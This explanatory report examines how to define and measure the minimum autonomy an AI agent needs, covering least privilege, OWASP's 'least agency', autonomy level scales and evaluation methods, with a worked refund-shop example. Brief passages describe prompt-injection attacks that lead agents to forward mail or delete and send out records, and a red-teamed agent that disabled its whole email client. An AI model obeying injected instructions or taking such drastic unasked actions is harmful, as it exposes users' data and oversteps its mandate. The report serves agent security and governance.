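# Defining and measuring the minimum autonomy an AI agent needs for a task

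## What does it mean to give an AI agent only the autonomy a task needs?

An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model, usually a large language model, to take actions towards a goal over several steps. While a chatbot can answer a question about a late parcel, an agent can look up the order, write to the courier and refund the postage. It does this through tools, which are ordinary pieces of software, such as a database query or a payments interface, that developers connect to the model. The model receives a description of each tool and produces a structured request to use one. A host program runs the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. Permissions are the rules that determine which requests succeed. For example, a database's permissions might let the agent read a record but not delete one.

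The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have issued joint guidance on AI agents, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. They advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, to limit its permissions to the minimum that approved tasks require, and to increase its independence in steps. Such advice depends on two assumptions, neither of them obvious: that someone can measure how much autonomy an agent has, and that each task has some minimum amount that is enough. An organisation that cannot measure autonomy cannot know whether it has followed the advice.

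### Autonomy and agency

The word "autonomy" is often used both for how independently an agent works and for how much it can do. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) use it only for the first, meaning how far developers have designed an agent to work without its user's involvement, which can range from direct control to light supervision. They call the second "agency", roughly how much the agent is able to do. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy and low agency if it works through large volumes of sums in the background with nobody watching. An agent with many tools that stops to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

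Feng and colleagues define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which is hard to audit. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) define it as what the system can perceive and affect, given its tools and the data it can access. An engineer can check this definition against a list of settings. They also make agency relative to the task. A second search tool that finds the same records as the first adds no agency, because it doesn't let the agent achieve anything new.

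Two of their cases have opposite combinations of reach and independence. The "Supertool" has great reach but almost no independence. A person triggers every step and the agent executes it, such as updating a database record or sending a formal notice. The "Autonomous Monitor" continuously scans new legislation, writes briefings and posts them to an internal dashboard. Nobody approves its work in advance, but it has read-only access to outside sources and cannot alter any official record.

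Different controls limit autonomy and agency. Requiring a clerk to approve each payment lowers an agent's autonomy but not its agency, since an approved payment is just as hard to reverse as an unapproved one. Taking away the payments tool lowers its agency. Safin and Balta also argue that an agent with more autonomy should have less agency, because the longer it works alone, the fewer chances a person has to catch a mistake. They draw this as a set of curves but assume no formal relationship behind them, and it is safest to read it as a rule of thumb for designers.

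### From least privilege to least agency

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed to complete the job. The principle's main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, but it also reduces interactions among privileged programs, which leaves fewer openings for improper use (passage reproduced in *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege*, Shostack + Friends Blog, 2005).

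Applying the principle requires knowing what the job is. Programmers know this for a payroll program because they specified its operations, but an agent works out its operations as it goes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) contrasts earlier software agents, which had predefined sets of actions, with present ones, which turn a goal in ordinary language into a plan and choose tools from written descriptions. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), a general-purpose agent needs different authority for different tasks, and its needs can change midway as it uncovers new subgoals, so one set of permissions wide enough for everything will often exceed what any single task requires. Under the principle as described in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agent's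 scope should follow the current task, and any widening should need explicit authorisation.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its ranked lists of software security risks, extended the idea beyond permissions. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, the sixth entry in its 2025 list for applications that use language models, covers systems in which unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output can lead to damaging actions, whatever caused that output. OWASP traces the weakness to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy, and gives an example that involves all three. An assistant has access to someone's mailbox to summarise incoming mail. An attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions (a prompt injection), and the model follows them, searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. The functionality is excessive because the developer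 chose a mail plug-in that can send as well as read. The permissions are excessive because the assistant's login to the mail service allows sending. The autonomy is excessive because mail goes out without the user pressing "send". Fixing any one of these would block the leak. OWASP's "agency" is therefore broader than Safin and Balta's, and includes what Feng and colleagues would call autonomy.

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that OWASP had already dealt with excessive agency but felt it had to go deeper. In December 2025 it published a separate risk list for agents. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the list introduces a principle of "least agency", which means granting an agent only the minimum autonomy it requires for safe, bounded tasks. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that OWASP recommends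 this principle, together with least privilege for tools, as a defence against tool misuse.

An agent's freedom to act without oversight needs limits, as do its permissions. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes an attack on an agent with a tool that accepts requests such as "clean old items and provide a summary". A crafted input leads the agent to treat valid records as old. The agent deletes them, then uses an email tool that it legitimately holds to send the summary and the affected data to an outsider. Every step is within its permissions, so a review that checked only whether each permission had a purpose could have approved this agent. The agent had too much freedom to chain permitted actions together without anyone checking. Practitioners appear to worry about this more than they did. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*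 reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of language-model risks.

In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) proposes an alternative to least agency, arguing that a review of one agent's permissions misses what several agents can do together. An agent with no access to confidential files may still have the authority to approve another agent's access. Parisel therefore maps the influence between agents as a graph. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if the two can message each other, provided that their actions are also far enough apart in the organisation. The distance between two actions has a basic value of 2^−(2*D*+1), where *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both actions' resources. This value is 1/2 when only the company as a whole contains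 both, 1/8 one level down and 1/32 at the level below that. A multiplier between 1 and 2 raises it for sensitive resources. An agent's "effective autonomy" then includes the actions of every agent it can reach along the arrows.

This measure of exposure is deliberately pessimistic, since Parisel does not claim that every path gives real command over the agent at the end of it. A security owner picks the distance at which an arrow counts, and the calculation does not include the agent's task. It can therefore help compare the danger of two configurations, but it cannot show whether either is enough for the work. Parisel's complaint about isolated reviews still holds, because the list of an agent's own permissions can understate its reach.

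### One hundred refund requests

A shop's refund requests can help show how much autonomy is enough. The shop has 100 customers waiting for an answer about a refund and an agent with eight tools. Settling a request means checking the claim against the order, paying the right amount or refusing with a reason, telling the customer, and closing the ticket.

| Tool | What the agent can do with it |
|---|---|
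| Read ticket | See the customer's request |
| Read order | See what the customer bought, when, and for how much |
| Draft reply | Write an answer that stays inside the shop's system |
| Save note | Add an internal note to the case |
| Close ticket | Mark the request as settled |
| Send reply | Send the answer to the customer |
| Issue refund | Pay money back |
| Bulk-edit accounts | Change many customers' accounts at once |

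The task doesn't require the last tool, which is there because it came with the customer-service software, much as the ability to send messages came with OWASP's mail plug-in. The other tools differ in how hard a mistake would be to correct. Safin and Balta place drafts and pending notes a level below final submissions and payments, because staff can easily amend a draft but may need a formal procedure to take back a payment. The requests also come from outsiders, and any of them could contain hidden instructions.

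The six agencies describe a related case in which an organisation uses an agent to sort support tickets and look up account details. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another supplier without thoroughly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker then compromises the component. Because the agent relies on old permission decisions instead of checking each request afresh, the attacker can invoke sensitive account functions, and then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

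### What the minimum depends on

Minimum autonomy is the least independence and reach a given agent needs to complete a given task to a stated standard, within a stated budget of human effort. The term loosely covers agency as well as autonomy, and OWASP's advice also combines the two. A configuration of tools, permissions and approvals is sufficient if the agent meets the standard within the budget with that configuration. The minimum is the smallest sufficient configuration.

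How much autonomy to give an agent depends partly on the task. If the shop wanted only draft replies for its staff to finish, the agent would not need to send, refund or close anything. The right amount also depends on the standard the work must meet. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, counts target levels of reliability, speed and safety among the properties of a goal. Suppose the agent, working alone, gets four requests in 100 wrong. A shop that tolerates five errors can leave it alone, but a shop that tolerates only one needs somebody to check its decisions before money moves. If a weaker agent got 20 wrong, even the more tolerant shop would need checks, so the agent's capability matters too.

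The definition also needs a budget of human effort, which is easier to overlook. Without one, the minimum autonomy is zero for any task that people can do themselves. Suppose a clerk working alone settles a request in six minutes, so all 100 take ten hours. If the shop is willing to spend those ten hours, it needs no agent. Taken literally, "no more autonomy than the task needs" would then rule agents out of most office work.

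Suppose the stricter shop, which tolerates only one error, allows one hour of the clerk's time, and checking a case the agent has prepared takes 20 seconds. The clerk can check all 100 cases in about 33 minutes and redo the four wrong ones in another 24, which fits within the hour. The agent therefore never has to make a payment without approval. But it still needs the refund tool, because sending each reply, making each payment and closing each ticket by hand would take the clerk another 30 seconds per request. That would add 50 minutes and push the total past an hour. The time budget can therefore determine the agent's reach as well as its independence.

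With ten minutes, the clerk can check 30 cases at most, so at least 70 go through unchecked. The more tolerant shop can accept that if it has the better agent. With the weaker agent, 30 random checks would catch about six of the 20 errors. Unless that agent can flag its own doubtful cases, no configuration is sufficient, so the task has no minimum. The shop would have to find more human time, accept a lower standard or get a better agent. A full count of human time also includes the hours people spend tailoring permissions and writing rules. A shop can spread those hours over many batches of refunds but would have to count them all toward a one-off job.

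People use "autonomy" for three separate quantities, which are easy to confuse. The first is how far an agent can work to the required standard without help. Shavit and colleagues describe something close to this as "independent execution", the extent to which a system can reliably achieve its goals with limited human intervention. The second is how much autonomy the agent's developers and deployers grant it. Feng and colleagues define autonomy this way and argue that it is a design decision, since a highly capable agent can still be required to consult its user before every action. The third, which least agency adds, is how much autonomy the task needs.

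A good test score is evidence of how much autonomy an agent can sustain, but it is not a reason to grant that much. If the shop's agent could settle all 100 requests unaided, and the clerk has an hour to spare for approvals, the task doesn't require letting it pay refunds without approval, even if the agent would never make a mistake. It is worse when a task needs more autonomy than the agent can sustain, because granting more autonomy then only lets the agent's errors through.

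Even if each tool has just three settings (withheld, available with a person's approval, freely available), eight tools allow 3^8 = 6,561 configurations, not counting limits on refund size or on which orders the agent may read. If the strict shop raises its budget to two hours, at least two quite different configurations are sufficient. In the first, the agent has only the two reading tools and the tools for drafts and notes. It works through all 100 cases alone, then the clerk checks them, sends the replies, pays the refunds and closes the cases. In the second, the agent has seven tools, and the clerk sits with it and approves each case before any reply or money goes out. The first configuration gives the agent fewer tools, but the second has it run for less time before a person looks at its work. The shop cannot call either one the minimum until it has a measure that ranks them.

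## Can levels of autonomy serve as a measuring scale?

One way to rank configurations is to sort them into numbered levels of autonomy, as engineers did long before language-model agents existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how operators and computers share the remote control of undersea vehicles. Their ten-level scale runs from a person doing the whole job to a computer that decides what to do, does it, and decides whether to tell the operator.

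A more familiar scale, SAE International's engineering standard *J3016* (2021), defines six levels of driving automation. At Level 0, a person does all the driving. A Level 1 feature either steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 feature does both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, but a person must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system can bring the car to safety without help, and a Level 5 system can also drive anywhere a typical driver could.

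SAE International's Levels 1 to 4 of driving automation apply only within an "operational design domain", the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the feature, such as certain roads, speeds or weather. SAE acknowledges that what a system does and where it does it are separate dimensions, which its standard combines into one set of levels for simplicity. A higher-level system can therefore be easier to build than a lower-level one. Airport shuttles on enclosed courses have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car that can handle open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. An accurate description of a feature has to include both its level and its domain.

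### Three scales for AI agents

Feng and colleagues base their five levels of autonomy on the user's role. They illustrate the levels with the same agent, model and tools throughout, and with one request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At Level 1, the user plans the research, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on demand. At Level 2, the user and agent divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time. At Level 3, the agent plans and carries out the research but asks the user which literature to explore further. At Level 4, the agent returns to the user only when it needs something like a password or a sign-off. At Level 5, the agent delivers a finished report, and the user can read its activity log or switch it off but cannot steer it.

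*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the driving levels instead. Its levels rise with the range of tasks an agent can do without oversight. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) also starts from the driving levels but focuses more on how control passes between person and machine. Its example of Level 3 is a surgical robot that can suture a wound alone but calls a surgeon if unexpected bleeding occurs.

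| Level | Feng and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Mirsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | Acts only as a person dictates | Follows a fixed sequence |
| 1 | User is an operator | Does a single task automatically | Supports what a person does |
| 2 | User is a collaborator | Does a range of tasks, with a person ready to take control at any time | Does well-defined sub-tasks alone |
| 3 | User is a consultant | Does most tasks alone, with a person's input on critical decisions | Works alone in some conditions and decides when to hand back control |
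| 4 | User is an approver | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances | Works alone continuously, but a person can override it |
| 5 | User is an observer | Does all tasks without oversight | Works alone in all conditions |

The levels do not correspond across scales, so a Level 3 agent on one scale may well be a Level 2 or Level 4 agent on another.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) applied Mirsky's scale to agents that twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, with an email account and unrestricted shell access, so it could freely run commands on that machine. Some also had administrator rights. Shapira and colleagues still place the agents at Level 2, because they could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence and hand it to their owner. For example, one agent had no tool for deleting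 emails, so it disabled its whole email client to keep something confidential, without properly checking that the information was gone.

Level 2 seems to fit Mirsky's definitions, but it is a poor guide to how much damage these agents could do. A low level is also a strange goal, because an agent that learned to notice its limits and call for help would be safer but would move up to Level 3.

### Adding a second axis

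Safin and Balta rate an agent's reach, which they call agency, separately from its autonomy. They adapt Feng and colleagues' five levels for autonomy and add five for agency. At agency Level 1, the model works only with text that someone gives it. Level 2 adds safe local tools, such as a checker for missing fields in a form, and Level 3 adds read-only access to outside sources. At Level 4, the agent can also make changes that are easy to reverse, such as drafts and pending records. Level 5 adds changes that are hard to reverse, such as payments and final submissions.

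They describe four example configurations, including the Supertool and the Autonomous Monitor from the previous section.

| | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Low agency** | Baseline: a person pastes in a document and copies out the summary | Autonomous Monitor: the agent scans new legislation and writes briefings |
| **High agency** | Supertool: the agent updates official records when a person triggers each step | Transformative Agent: the agent runs a whole procurement process while a person watches |

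The Baseline is safe but saves hardly any work. The Transformative Agent would be the most valuable of the four but is the hardest to deploy, because models still make mistakes and the law often requires a person to be involved.

Safin and Balta argue for trading autonomy against agency mainly for the sake of reliability. An agent that works alone has nobody to correct it, so they argue it should have only the tools it can handle without help. The EU AI Act also supports this trade-off, because it requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Safin and Balta draw qualitative curves that connect configurations that are equally "viable" under a deployment's constraints, and they say that applying the curves to a real deployment will take further empirical work.

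Suppose, using invented figures, that the refund shop's agent gets four cases in 100 wrong, and that correcting a bad draft takes a minute while recovering a bad refund takes 30. If the agent drafts 100 replies between checks, the shop can expect about four minutes of corrections. If it pays refunds unsupervised, the shop can expect the same after little more than three cases (3.3 × 0.04 × 30 ≈ 4). The agent with the more consequential tool does need closer supervision, as Safin and Balta argue. How much closer depends on the error rate and the time it takes to correct errors. A quantitative curve would need both, but a level specifies neither. Safin and Balta also accept that a task which needs Level 4 approval with a weak model may be safe at Level 5 with a stronger one.

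Their argument is about which combinations are too risky, not what a task requires. A shop with only ten minutes of a clerk's time may need an agent that pays most refunds without approval, which puts it high on both axes. The trade-off gives the shop a reason to worry about that configuration, but it doesn't identify a lower one that would do the job.

### Placing the refund agent on the scales

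If the strict shop raises its limit on the clerk's time from one hour to two, both configurations from the end of the previous section meet its standard. In the *drafting setup*, the agent only reads, drafts and saves notes, and the clerk does the rest after all 100 cases are ready. In the *approval setup*, the agent uses seven tools, and the clerk approves each case as the agent works through them.

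| Scale | Drafting setup | Approval setup | Which is lower? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 5 | 4 | Approval setup |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | 2 | 3 | Drafting setup |
| Mirsky | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| Safin and Balta | Autonomy 5, agency 4 | Autonomy 4, agency 5 | Neither |

Feng and colleagues rate an agent by how far it works without its user. The drafting agent runs from start to finish with nobody involved, much like the Level 5 agent that delivers a finished report. The approval agent is at Level 4 because it stops for the clerk's sign-off.

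The order reverses on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, because the drafting agent does fewer kinds of task than the approval agent. The drafting agent leaves the sending, paying and closing to the clerk, so Level 2 is the nearest fit. The fit is poor, though, because Level 2 also requires a person to stay engaged, and this clerk is elsewhere while the agent works. The approval agent does most of the tasks and relies on the clerk for the critical decisions, which puts it at Level 3. The two setups tie on Mirsky's scale, because both use the same agent, which does a defined piece of work and does not decide when to hand over unless it can flag its own doubtful cases.

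Some of these placements are open to dispute. If the task is "settle 100 requests" instead of "prepare 100 cases", the clerk does a large share of it, and the drafting agent looks more like a Level 2 collaborator on Feng and colleagues' scale. Its level would drop from 5 to 2 with no change to the agent, its tools or the clerk's working day.

### Looking for the lowest level

Feng and colleagues' levels are ordered but not evenly spaced. In one of their examples, a Level 5 agent can earn revenue on its own, while a Level 4 agent fails a test of the same ability because it needs a user's approval. If the user would simply click "approve", the two agents carry similar risks. The step from Level 1 to Level 2, where the agent first works on its own tasks, could matter far more.

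Uneven spacing doesn't rule out a minimum, since finding the smallest of several things requires only an order. It becomes a problem when someone has to trade one scale against another. Adding up Safin and Balta's levels gives both refund setups a score of nine. A shop that fears bad payments might number the top agency level 10 instead of 5, which keeps the levels in the same order but makes the scores 9 for the drafting setup and 14 for the approval setup. Renumbering the top autonomy level in the same way reverses the result. Without some outside judgement about how much each level matters, neither setup is the minimum. (Someone who rates the drafting agent as a Level 2 collaborator would find it lower on both axes, so even the existence of a minimum can depend on how one draws the boundary of the task.)

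Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have a similar difficulty with their separate scale for efficacy, their term for an agent's causal impact. They give the same score to an agent with comprehensive control of a simulated environment and to one with tightly limited actions in the physical world. They describe such scores as heuristics that need more precise analysis in each case.

Some scales have no clear order. SAE International states that its levels are "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that they are categories and Level 4 is not better or more sophisticated than Level 3. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-level scale of allowed autonomy for companies, developed largely at ExxonMobil. At the lowest level, an agent carries out small tasks when a person tells it to. At the next level up, it only gives advice and people do everything else.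 A company that always chose the lower level would therefore choose an agent that closes a ticket on a clerk's command over one that only recommends which tickets to close.

Some scales also mix independence with ability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as a capacity to act without outside direction, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) uses a similar definition. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) treats autonomy as a "capability boundary", the most complex task that an agent can reliably handle without help. If the refund shop switched to a better model without changing any settings, its agent could rise on such a scale. The shop could then lower the agent's level by going back to the worse model, but that isn't what the advice to limit autonomy means.

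Zheng and colleagues avoid this by rating ability on its own five-level scale. An agent's ability sets a ceiling on its allowed autonomy, and reviewers then choose a level at or below the ceiling whose risk the company can accept. In their example, they rate a data engineering agent as highly capable but deliberately hold it to a lower level of allowed autonomy. Separating the two is useful, but reviewers use the procedure to find a level of autonomy that is safe enough to allow, and the task might need less.

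A single label also hides differences between the steps of a task. Safin and Balta describe a public body's agent that classifies incoming documents and emails them to the right department. It works at autonomy Level 5 when its classifier is confident, and at Level 4 when confidence is low and the document goes to an expert. SAE International similarly assigns levels to a car's features because one vehicle can offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking. In the approval setup, the refund agent reads orders without asking anyone but needs the clerk's approval to pay. Giving each step its own level would record this difference, but it would replace one number with seven, and each of two setups could easily be lower than the other on some steps.

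Levels are coarse, too. The refund agent's eight tools allow 6,561 configurations even with three settings each. Safin and Balta's two axes combine to give 25 positions, so at least one position must contain 263 or more configurations. An agent that can refund up to $20 with approval shares a position with one that can refund $2,000 with approval, although least privilege would distinguish them.

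On Feng and colleagues' scale, a low level of autonomy does not guarantee that a person is involved, because the "user" can be another AI agent. An agent that consults a second agent before every step has little autonomy on this scale, but if nobody supervises the second agent, the two may be working without any people.

### Levels as a design vocabulary

Most of these scales are not presented as measuring instruments. SAE International describes its standard as a convention for clear communication. It says that no complete set of tests could establish a feature's level, so manufacturers assign the level based on what they designed the feature to do. A Level 3 car remains Level 3 even if the person meant to take over has fallen asleep. Feng and colleagues likewise describe levels to help developers choose one, and raise different design questions for each. At Level 3, a developer has to work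 out when the agent should consult its user, and at Level 4, how to stop users from approving everything without reading it.

A rough order is often enough for such purposes. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng and colleagues' levels to help sort a company's agents by risk, with more rigorous controls at higher levels. A company can review Level 4 agents more strictly than Level 3 agents without knowing how much riskier they are. Zheng and colleagues keep to five levels partly because lawyers and risk staff have to use them as well as engineers, and a complicated scheme would make inconsistent use more likely.

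This is a good defence of levels, and it allows a limited kind of minimum. If the task, the model and the tools stay fixed and only the user's role varies, Feng and colleagues' levels form a single ordered list. The strict refund shop, which tolerates one error in 100, could try its seven-tool agent at each level while keeping its original budget of one hour of the clerk's time. Level 5 fails because the agent alone makes four errors. Level 4 works because the clerk can check all 100 cases and redo the four bad ones in about 57 minutes. At Level 3 the agent would also ask for guidance along the way, and the clerk has less than three minutes left to give it, or under two seconds per case. At lower levels the clerk would do still more of the work. Level 4 is therefore the minimum for that agent with those tools, but the shop can't use this result to decide whether the agent should have all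 seven. Feng and colleagues propose a test called assisted evaluation that finds the level in much the same way, by increasing the user's involvement until the agent succeeds.

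## How is an agent's autonomy measured?

The strict refund shop found its level by running the agent at several settings and timing the clerk. Researchers have measured autonomy in four other ways. Some measure how much autonomy people have granted an agent, and others measure how much it can sustain while meeting a required standard. None measures how much autonomy a task needs, although one of them could if run in reverse.

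| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Which autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code inspection | The agent's source code | A low, middle or high rating on five attributes | Granted |
| Assisted evaluation | Test tasks, a success threshold and a helper | A level from 1 to 5 | Sustainable |
| Capability threshold | Results on tasks of graded difficulty | The hardest tasks the agent can do reliably enough | Sustainable |
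| Usage records | Logs of real use | Running times and rates of human involvement | Granted, to the extent that the agent uses it |

### Reading the code

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) rate agents by reading their orchestration code, the software that passes information between the model, its tools and its user. This costs less than a live test and avoids the risk of damage, because the agent doesn't have to be run. Their pilot study rates applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents, on five attributes.

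| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Specific tools set up in advance | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container that protects the host machine | Access to both the internet and the host machine |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a limit on the number of rounds | No limit |
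| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Actions and environment concern an agent's reach, so the method measures agency as well as autonomy. Some ratings depend largely on a single line of code, such as AutoGen's setting for human input, which can be "always", "terminate" or "never".

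Three researchers rated ten applications and agreed on final scores. Eight could run any code, seven had an unconstrained environment, and seven never consulted the user. Five fit all three descriptions. Most developers had kept the AutoGen framework's default settings, so the people who write a framework may strongly influence how much autonomy agents get.

The researchers' ratings had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64. This statistic compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

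κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P* is the share of pairs of ratings that match, and *P*ₑ is the share that would match if the raters had assigned the same mix of ratings at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, values above about 0.6 count as substantial agreement.

Kappa was highest for orchestration, at 0.67, and lowest for actions, at 0.30. The low value for actions is surprising, since an agent's code should show what it can do. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can add custom tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, which makes an agent's possible actions harder to trace.

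The lower kappa for actions may also partly reflect how kappa corrects for chance agreement. In the final scores for actions, eight applications were "higher" and two were "middle". If the researchers' individual ratings had the same split, they would have agreed by chance on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs, and a kappa of 0.30 would mean they agreed on about 78% in total. The same calculation for orchestration, where the scores were more spread out, gives about 80%, so the researchers may have agreed about actions almost as often as they did about orchestration. Neither kappa is precise, because there were only ten applications.

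Human involvement is also hard to rate from the setting alone. An agent set to "always" can carry on after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply. In two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, only one sub-agent involves a person. Yet their final scores are at opposite ends of the scale for human involvement, possibly because the person is a fallback in one and the main source of input in the other. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They suggest that the answer may depend on the kind of action awaiting approval.

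An inspector who read the refund agent's code would find the payments tool and the step that requires the clerk's approval, but could not tell whether the clerk reads each case before approving it. The inspector would also give the agent the same ratings whether the shop wanted it to settle requests or only draft replies, because the ratings don't take the task into account.

### Adding help until the agent succeeds

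Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a cheap preliminary check but argue that it misses how users and agents interact. They propose assisted evaluation, in which the agent attempts test tasks with a helper, either a person or another AI agent. The evaluator first chooses a success threshold. In the first round the helper does nothing, and an agent that reaches the threshold is at Level 5. If it falls short, the helper approves or rejects its actions in the next round, as a Level 4 user would. If that isn't enough, the helper also gives advice, as a Level 3 user would, and so on down the scale. The helper keeps a log, which the evaluator uses to assign the level once the agent succeeds. To save money, the evaluator can start at the level they expect and move up or down.

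An agent's measured autonomy level depends on the success threshold chosen. Suppose an agent succeeds on 72% of tasks alone, 86% with approvals and 93% with consultation. The same agent would be at Level 3 with a threshold of 90%, Level 4 with 85% and Level 5 with 70%.

The test starts with no human help and stops as soon as the agent succeeds, so it finds the most autonomy the agent can sustain. This suits the "autonomy certificates" that Feng and colleagues propose. Outside bodies would issue these certificates to state the highest level at which an agent can operate with a given model, set of tools and environment.

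Finding the least autonomy a task needs requires a search in the opposite direction. Feng and colleagues do not describe one, so this report proposes its own method, which is not an established one. The evaluator starts at the highest level that meets the threshold and lowers the agent's autonomy one level at a time, recording how much human time each level takes. The search ends when the human time exceeds the budget. The minimum is the lowest level that met the threshold within the budget.

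The table continues the example with invented figures for human time and for the two lowest levels.

| Level | Success rate | Human time per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72% | 0 minutes |
| 4 | 86% | 35 minutes |
| 3 | 93% | 60 minutes |
| 2 | 95% | 150 minutes |
| 1 | 96% | 400 minutes |

With a threshold of 90% and a budget of three hours, the minimum is Level 2, even though the agent can sustain Level 3. With a budget of 90 minutes, both searches end at Level 3, and with 45 minutes, no level works.

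One objection is that the reverse search tends to use all the time available, so its result is sensible only if someone sets a sensible budget. In the first case, the organisation uses an extra 90 minutes to raise the success rate from 93% to 95%. If it thinks that gain isn't worth the time, its true budget is less than three hours.

Both searches also assume that more human help produces better work, but Feng and colleagues point out that users can introduce errors when the material is too complex for them to follow. An evaluator who suspects this should test every level instead of stopping early. The result also depends on the helper's skill, since an expert who spots bad actions might get an agent over the threshold with approvals alone, while a novice might not.

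The results are noisy as well. With 100 tasks per round, the 95% confidence interval is about 78% to 91% for the 86% success rate and about 86% to 97% for the 93% rate. Both intervals include the 90% threshold, so the evaluator cannot be confident that Level 4 fails or that Level 3 succeeds. About 500 tasks per round would be enough to tell, but the helper would need twelve and a half hours to get through them at Level 2. An AI helper would be cheaper, but it might not catch the same mistakes as the person who will eventually do the job.

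### Finding the hardest tasks an agent can do

Lassiter and Bent note that most evaluations of autonomy rely mainly on capability benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks that agents usually attempt without a helper. If the evaluator sorts the tasks by difficulty, the results can show the difficulty at which the agent stops being reliable.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* measures difficulty by counting steps. It starts with a record of an agent's work and groups low-level actions into meaningful steps, so that several clicks to change the font of a title might count as one. The number of these steps is the task's complexity, *k*. The agent's autonomy is then the highest complexity at which its success rate, SR(*k*), reaches a chosen threshold *H*:

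Autonomy = max {*k* : SR(*k*) ≥ *H*}

If an agent succeeds on 92% of one-step tasks, 85% of two-step tasks, 81% of three-step tasks and 64% of four-step tasks, its autonomy at an 80% success threshold is 3. For a task with more than three steps, the paper recommends dividing the work into simpler subtasks that the agent can do more reliably.

A language model checked the step counts by comparing pairs of tasks from adjacent complexity levels. It judged the task with more steps to be more complex in 82.6% of comparisons, so the count was a reasonable but imperfect guide. The formula also assumes that an agent that can do complex tasks can do simpler ones, so an agent that failed at complexities 4 and 5 but succeeded at 6 would score 6. This could happen in practice, because the same paper found that agents struggled to find information and coordinate with others, particularly on simpler tasks.

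The evaluation nonprofit METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced its "50% time horizon", the human completion time of tasks that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. One can write the curve as

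*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time a person would take, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty, though many people misread it as the length of time an agent can work alone. According to the paper, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Under METR's rules, repetition doesn't make a task longer, so a thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task. The shop's 100 refund requests take the clerk six minutes each, so they count as a six-minute task, even though the whole batch takes ten hours.

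A 50% success rate is also far too low for most work. If *b* is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of three hours and a 99% horizon of about seven minutes. The strict shop, which tolerates one error in 100, would use the 99% horizon. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could skew the results.

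An average can also hide which tasks an agent will fail. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company would want to know which group its task belongs to before deciding how much help the agent needs.

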